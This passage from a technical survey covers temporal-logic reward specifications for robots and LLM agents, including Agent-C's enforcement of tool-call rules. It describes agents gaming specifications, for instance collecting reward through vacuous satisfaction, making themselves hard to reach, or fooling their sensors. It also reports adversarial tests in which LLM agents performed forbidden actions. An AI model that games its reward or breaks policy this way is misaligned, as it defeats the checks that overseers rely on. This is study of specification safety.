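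In the easier of two tests, the algorithm received one unfinished demonstration and started with the rules that the robot had to charge and avoid lava. In the harder test, it received two complete demonstrations and had to learn the whole task. It found a machine with the drying rule in both tests. In the easier test, it needed fewer than six guesses to find a probable machine. It took 353 seconds, compared with 820 for a search that tried machines in order of size. In the harder test, the times were 542 and 617 seconds.

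The learned machines differed from the true one in how they treated runs that continue after charging. On this map, the robot could do little of significance between reaching the charger and the end of the planning horizon, so the demonstrations couldn't show which treatment was correct. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of learning from demonstrations. For example, if a task forbids a colour that never appears on the map, no demonstration on that map can reveal the rule.

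All three papers also use the drying task or a close variant, so they provide little evidence about other tasks. Later researchers have tried the same general approach elsewhere. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, use a genetic algorithm to build temporal-logic constraints without templates, and reinforcement learning to find a policy that obeys them. They report that their method outperformed earlier ones on four tasks and transferred successfully to a real robot that inserts a peg into a shallow hole. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, also do without the list of colours. They study when states and policies alone contain enough information to recover a reward machine and its labelling function, and demonstrate the method on gridworlds.

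### Keeping several formulas and asking

When demonstrations fit several formulas, a robot can keep more than one under consideration. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) assign a probability to each of several LTL formulas and update the probabilities as evidence arrives. Each formula is a list of clauses about what must always hold, what must eventually happen and the order of events. If a formula with N clauses fits an acceptable run, its likelihood is proportional to 2ᴺ, so formulas with more clauses still have an advantage. The original score would give the same factor if random actions satisfied each clause independently half the time.

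In their example, a robot is setting a table and considers two formulas:

- With probability 0.3, it must place the bowl, never place the fork, and place the plate before the bowl.
- With probability 0.7, it must place the bowl and never place the fork.

A cautious robot puts down the plate and then the bowl, which satisfies both formulas. But if the plate is optional, the robot will keep following a rule that nobody wanted. Repeating the same correct demonstration makes this worse, because each repetition further favors the stricter formula.

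The robot can find out which formula is correct by placing only the bowl and asking whether that was acceptable. It currently gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. Placing the plate and then the bowl would be acceptable under both formulas, and placing the fork under neither, so it would learn nothing from asking about those runs. The robot therefore asks about a run whose probability of being acceptable is as close as possible to 0.5.

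In simulations, Shah and colleagues compared a learner that asked questions as well as seeing demonstrations with one that only saw demonstrations. They used 200 randomly chosen formulas for each number of questions from one to six, and gave both learners the same total number of runs. The learners ended up about equally certain, but the beliefs of the one that asked questions were closer to the true formula. Without questions, the learner could become confident in a formula with too many constraints.

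They then asked 27 people to teach a real robot to set a table. Each person gave two demonstrations and answered three questions, and the robot made no mistakes in its test runs. Even so, the true formula was the most probable one for only 14 of the 21 people who taught the first task and 2 of the 6 who taught the second. A robot can therefore behave correctly in a few tests without having the right formula.

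Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, rely almost entirely on questions. Their program starts with a few labelled runs and lists all formulas up to a certain size that are consistent with them. It then picks two formulas, finds a run that satisfies only one of them, and asks the teacher whether that run is acceptable. Each answer eliminates at least one of the two. The teacher can also give hints in ordinary language, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup".

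In tests, the program found all 36 target formulas when it compared every remaining candidate. After an initial ten labelled runs, it needed fewer than seven questions on average, even with up to 5.1 million candidates. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. But the teacher was simulated, and a person who labels runs inconsistently could cause the program to eliminate the target formula. The guarantee also applies only if the target is among the candidates.

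The recording can also contain errors. If a colour sensor misses the brown tile, a careful demonstration looks as if the robot charged while wet. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, group each recorded run with all the runs that differ from it in at most a fixed number of propositions. They then look for the smallest formula that gives the right label to at least one run in each group. They can also allow a certain share of the groups to fail. The groups grow quickly as more errors are allowed. In a ten-step run with four colours, allowing one error gives 41 possible runs and allowing two gives 821.

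Both of these 2026 methods use examples of acceptable and unacceptable runs and select small formulas rather than narrow ones, without comparing demonstrators with random actions. This avoids the pressure towards a formula that just lists the demonstrations, but someone has to label the runs, which the original method didn't require.

Both methods also use future-time operators, although a learner for LTLf can find past-time formulas too if one reverses the labelled runs first and swaps the operators in the result. Roy and Huang's main example is a robot that must deliver each object before it picks up another:

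G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)).

If we replace the pickup with a bus ride and the delivery with a ticket purchase, and swap the operators, we get the past-time rule for bus tickets.

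## Where a formula and the intention behind it come apart

A formula can fit every demonstration and still reward behaviour that nobody wanted. The drying rule does so when it is the robot's only reward:

H((yellow ∧ O blue) → (¬blue S brown)).

### Rules that are never triggered

A robot that never charges obeys the drying rule at every step, because the "if" part of the rule is never true. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define the reward for "if A then B" so that an agent that avoids A receives 1, whether or not B is true.

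Suppose a wet robot has a 5% chance of slipping onto the charger on its way to the brown tile. It earns 0.95 on average if it makes the trip and 1 if it stands still. Even without that risk, it would gain nothing by charging.

The obvious repair is to add the goal O yellow with "and", so that standing still earns 0. The robot can still satisfy the drying rule vacuously by staying out of the water, which the designer doesn't mind. Vacuous satisfaction is a problem only if the designer wants the trigger to occur. Under the rule "every request has been answered", an agent could earn its reward by making itself hard to reach. Adding "there has been at least one answer" helps only until the first answer, because the bit for O then stays on.

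The repair also removes the incentive to obey the drying rule when the robot is wet and the map has no brown tile. Under the drying rule alone, waiting earns 1 and charging wet earns 0. When the reward also requires O yellow, both earn 0.

Two reward formulas can restore that reason, one for the drying rule and one for the rule and the goal together. If each is worth 1 at the end of the run, the robot earns 2 for succeeding, 1 for waiting and 0 for charging wet. But the designer is then choosing numbers again, and those numbers affect how much risk the robot takes. With these rewards, if an attempt will either succeed or break the rule, the robot will try rather than wait when its chance of success is above one half. Other rewards would move that threshold. An action mask that forbids charging while wet avoids having to choose these numbers.

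Vacuous satisfaction can also make test results look better than they are. Of the six four-tile runs labelled A to F, four obey the drying rule, but the robot charges after getting wet in only one of them, run B. A tester can count such runs with the formula O(yellow ∧ O blue). If no test run satisfies it, a perfect record is no evidence that the robot dries itself when it should.

### Labels that are wrong

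A formula's truth depends only on the propositions in it. In the drying rule, "brown" stands in for "the robot has dried off". If the heater under the brown tile is broken, the label is accurate but the robot stays wet. The robot also stays wet if a camera mislabels mud as a brown tile. In both cases, it can still charge and earn the full reward.

Such errors can have lasting effects because the formulas depend on past observations. One false "brown" makes ¬blue S brown true until the robot next steps into water. One false "yellow" makes O yellow true for the rest of the run, and one false "red" makes H ¬red false for the rest of the run. If a sensor falsely reports yellow in 1% of steps, and the errors are independent, the probability that O yellow has become true by mistake within 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

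Errors in practice are often not independent, and this caused some of the failures that Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. In one of their tasks, a robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. Suppose it gives a spot a 30% chance of containing gold. If it treats every dig there as an independent chance, its estimate of having found gold rises to 51% after two digs and 97% after ten. The correct figure is still 30%, because the spot either contains gold or doesn't.

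They compared three ways for an agent to keep track of a reward machine's memory state without access to the true labels:

- The naive agent takes the detector's best guess at each step as fact.
- The independent-update agent keeps a probability for each memory state and treats the errors at different steps as unrelated.
- The history-based agent uses a model that estimates the memory state from the complete history. In the three larger tasks, this model is a neural network.

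The test covered four simulated tasks, with eight training runs for each method. The history-based agent did about as well as one that received the true labels. The other two agents' results depended on the task. In a driving task, the agent's camera faced forwards, so it couldn't see the traffic light when it entered the junction in reverse. The naive agent often ran the red light that way. In a cleaning task, the independent-update agent often stayed in the entrance hall while its estimate of the probability that the kitchen was clean kept rising.

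Li and colleagues used the true labels to calculate the rewards during training, so these agents weren't rewarded for their mistakes. They acted badly because they had a poor estimate of what had happened. If the designer had calculated the rewards from the same detectors, reversing through a red light would have carried no penalty whenever the detector missed it, and training would have reinforced that behavior.

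A learner can also have to work out the reward machine from unreliable labels. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, tested this with sensors that were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. In one set of tasks, the agent moved around a grid of offices, for example to fetch and deliver coffee. In another, it had to touch moving coloured balls in a given order. Their program looks for a small machine that fits most of the recorded runs, giving less weight to uncertain runs, so the machine doesn't have to account for every sensor error. Their agent performed about as well as agents given a correct handwritten machine, and better than a neural network with memory but no machine. In the coffee task, it took longer to train than the agent with the handwritten machine because it first had to find one.

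This program rewards the agent when its estimated probability of having succeeded rises, and penalises it when its estimated probability of having failed rises. In principle, an agent could therefore earn rewards by making its estimate too optimistic. The environment accurately reports whether each run succeeded. The program searches for a new machine when its estimates differ from those reports too often, but a new machine wouldn't repair a sensor the agent had learned to fool.

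Neither paper gives the agent actions that alter its sensors, so these experiments provide little evidence about deliberate sensor manipulation. The driving agent comes closest to having such actions, since it can choose where its camera points. A designer can make manipulation harder by measuring the result as well as the means, for example by requiring both a visit to the brown tile and a low reading from a moisture sensor. This helps only if the two sensors don't fail for the same reason.

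### People who misread formulas

Even with perfect labels, the designer still has to write the formula correctly. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how well people understand linear temporal logic with future operators. They ran four rounds of questions, three with students in a university logic course (90, 57 and 11 people) and one with 29 researchers who had used the logic before. They chose the questions for the last three rounds partly from the answers to the first. The table gives the share of wrong answers in those three rounds.

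| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

These percentages probably overstate how often people get ordinary formulas wrong, because Greenman and colleagues deliberately kept questions that had produced many mistakes. The students also came from a single course. But the formulas were short, and even researchers made mistakes in more than a quarter of those they wrote.

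The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". The same slip in past-time LTL would be to drop the H from the drying rule and write

yellow → ¬(¬brown S blue).

If the designer checks this formula only at the end of a run, the robot can charge while wet, move to a plain tile and still earn the reward. The formula is true then because the robot isn't on a yellow tile at the last step.

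Another common mistake was overlooking that "a until b" requires b to happen eventually. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 did this at least once when they explained formulas in English. People could make the same mistake with "since", because a S b requires b to have happened, but the study didn't test past-time operators, so it can't show how often they do. Experts have made comparable slips, though, such as the misprinted bus-ticket formula and the non-standard "since" in Copilot's library.

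Reading a finished formula well enough to approve it is also difficult. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to check rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, which adds numerical measurements and time limits to the future operators. A rule was valid if every plan that satisfied it would win. In each of 30 cases, participants decided whether the rule was valid, impossible to satisfy, or loose enough to allow a losing plan. They received extra money for correct answers.

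On average, participants got 45% right. Half of the rules in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. More often than not, participants approved both the valid rules and the rules that allowed a loss, which are the ones a safety check most needs to catch. They were also almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Siu and colleagues showed some rules as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the formats. So unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty. To approve a rule, a person has to check every plan it allows, and a losing plan is easy to miss. People who knew formal logic did somewhat better, but only 13 of the 62 participants rated themselves as familiar with it.

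The best answer to this problem is to have the designer judge one run at a time instead of the whole formula. A program can search for a run that satisfies the formula but looks suspicious, such as one in which the robot never charges, and show it to the designer, who decides whether it is acceptable. Roy and Huang similarly use questions about individual runs to choose between two formulas. However, the program may not find the run that matters.

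### Language models as translators

Designers can also describe a task in plain language and ask a language model to write the formula. According to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), this is now the most common way to translate plain language into temporal logic, and language models do better than earlier neural translators on shared benchmarks.

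Models that translate natural language into temporal logic can still score poorly on a demanding test. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) measures how often a translation is equivalent to the correct formula when the model must use a given set of propositions.

| Translator | Same meaning as the correct formula |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 14.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five examples | 15.4% |
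| the paper's own system | 27.8% |

With five examples, 78.2% of GPT-4o's formulas were grammatically correct, so most of its wrong translations would have passed a syntax check. The models often used propositions that weren't on the list. Software can catch these errors by comparing names, but it can't as easily detect a formula that uses the right propositions to express the wrong rule.

Both of these general-purpose models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The scores also cover LTL in general, and a separate score for past-time formulas would be more informative here. A model might translate "has paid since the last delivery" more accurately with S than with "until", or it might do worse because its training data included fewer formulas with past operators.

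*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that people without training in formal methods find it hard to tell whether a grammatically correct formula means what they intended. It asks the model to explain which part of the formula corresponds to which part of the request, and discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. But a model that misunderstood the request can also write a convincing explanation of the wrong formula. Siu and colleagues also found that presenting a rule in English didn't noticeably help people find its faults.

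### Near misses and graded truth

A correct formula can still be hard to learn from. If the only reward comes when the gridworld task is complete, a robot that stops one tile short of the charger gets the same reward as one that never moves. If a new learner moves at random and completes the task once in a thousand runs, it needs a thousand runs on average to get its first reward.

The formula's monitor can provide some earlier feedback. Parac and colleagues use a standard method called potential-based shaping, which assigns a number Φ to each memory state and adds the reward

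γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

at every step. They set Φ to the number of memory states minus the smallest number of changes still needed for success. If a gridworld run ends when the robot charges, there are four memory states: dry, wet, succeeded and failed. Success is one change away from "dry" and two from "wet", so Φ is 3 for "dry" and 2 for "wet".

With γ = 0.9, drying off gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, and getting wet gives −1.2. Getting wet and then drying off is worth −1.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.57, the same as staying dry for two steps (−0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.3)), so the robot gains nothing by doing it. For this reason, shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal. But it gives no guidance within a single memory state. A dry robot receives −0.3 for every move that leaves it dry and uncharged, whether the move takes it towards the charger or away from it.

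Graded truth values can provide that guidance. Each proposition gets a value between 0 and 1 instead of being simply true or false. For example, "near the charger" might be 1 on the charger, 0.9 one tile away and 0.8 two tiles away. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* builds monitors for LTLf formulas with such values. The same rules also work for past-time operators:

| Formula | Graded value |
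|---|---|
| ¬a | 1 minus the value of a |
| a ∧ b | the smaller of the two values |
| a ∨ b | the larger of the two values |
| O a | the largest value of a so far |
| H a | the smallest value of a so far |
| a S b | m′ = max(b, min(a, m)), starting from m = 0 |

The last row is the usual update for "since" with "or" replaced by the maximum and "and" by the minimum. The monitor therefore stores a number instead of a bit.

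The AAAI 2026 paper compares graded monitors with true-or-false ones and with each environment's usual handwritten reward, in 12 simulated environments ranging from small grids to balancing and walking tasks. A separate score from 0 to 100%, hidden from the agent, measured how much of the task was complete at the end of each run. The table gives the average score over all of training for six of the environments.

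| Environment | Handwritten reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Island Navigation | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

The graded monitor scored higher than the true-or-false one in 11 of the 12 environments. The exception was Frozen Lake, even though the paper says the graded monitor consistently matches or outperforms the other. The advantage was large in Acrobot and Pendulum but under two percentage points in all three "safety gridworlds". The paper acknowledges that distance to the goal can mislead on a grid because it ignores obstacles. If lava lay between the robot and the charger, "near the charger" would reward the robot for walking into a dead end.

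In at least one environment, Cartpole, the comparison also favours the graded monitor by design. The completion score there averages the same two graded propositions that the monitor uses for its reward, "balanced" and "has reached the goal". The difference was still small, at 33.3% against 30.9%.

Grading makes a formula's meaning less clear. A value of 1 still means that the robot has done the task, but the meaning of 0.7 depends on the designer's scales. Because "and" takes the smaller value, the scales also determine which requirement the robot works on. If closeness to the charger is 0.6 and dryness is 0.5, only becoming drier raises the reward. If a more generous scale puts the same robot's dryness at 0.7, only moving closer raises it. An expected reward of 0.5 is also no longer a probability of success, since the robot could score 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, or score 0.5 every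 time.

Partial credit can add up to more than the reward for success. Suppose the run ends when the robot charges, and the robot receives the graded value of O near at every step. With γ = 0.9, waiting forever on the tile next to the charger earns 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9, while charging immediately earns 1. A designer can avoid this by rewarding only increases in the value, but a true-or-false reward for charging wouldn't have created the problem.

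### Rules for language-model agents

Language models increasingly act through tools, which are programs they can call to look up an order or issue a refund, for example. The history of an agent's tool calls is well suited to temporal rules because the software records exactly which calls the agent made, in what order and with what results. A company might require its agent to authenticate a customer before reading the customer's records. In past-time LTL, the condition for each attempt is

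readRecord → Y O authenticated.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C to enforce rules of this kind. Whenever the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the history and checks whether the extended history would break a rule. If so, it makes the model generate a different call. After too many failed attempts, it issues an error message that doesn't affect the records. Like an action mask, it prevents violations instead of withholding a reward afterwards.

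Agent-C's rule language can also compare the details of different calls. For example, a rule can let the agent read an order only if it has authenticated the person the order belongs to. A past-time formula could use a proposition such as "has authenticated the owner of this order", but then the labelling function would have to make the comparison.

The test used a standard set of simulated customer-service tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial tasks for each, in which the customer tries to get the agent to do something forbidden. The table shows results for two models from 2025. Each cell gives the figure without Agent-C, then the figure with it.

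| Model and setting | Obeyed the rules (ordinary tasks) | Obeyed the rules and completed the task (ordinary tasks) | Did the forbidden thing (adversarial tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 29.4% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% | 11.8% → 0% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 3.9% → 0% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% | 2.0% → 0% |

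The scores of 100% show that the enforcement works, but they only measure whether the agents follow rules that Agent-C already enforces. An agent that refused every request would also obey every "before" rule. The middle column is more informative because it also measures whether the agent did something useful. It rose in all four cases, though in the airline setting the agents still failed to complete more than half of the tasks. The last column is partly independent of the rules, because the researchers wrote a separate list of harmful actions for each adversarial task. But 17 such tasks per setting are too few to rule out rarer failures.

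The checks also take time. With the open model Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C and 333 seconds without it.

The researchers wrote the rules by hand from the companies' policies. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft rules from the same kind of text, and found that it tended to add checks that other rules already covered. These extra checks are fairly harmless, since they are more likely to block a legitimate call than to let a forbidden one through.

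Leaving out a check is more dangerous, and one of the handwritten rules seems to do this. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The rule printed in the paper accepts the original method or any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer. Unless the refund tool checks this itself, Agent-C would approve a refund to somebody else's gift card and count it as compliant.
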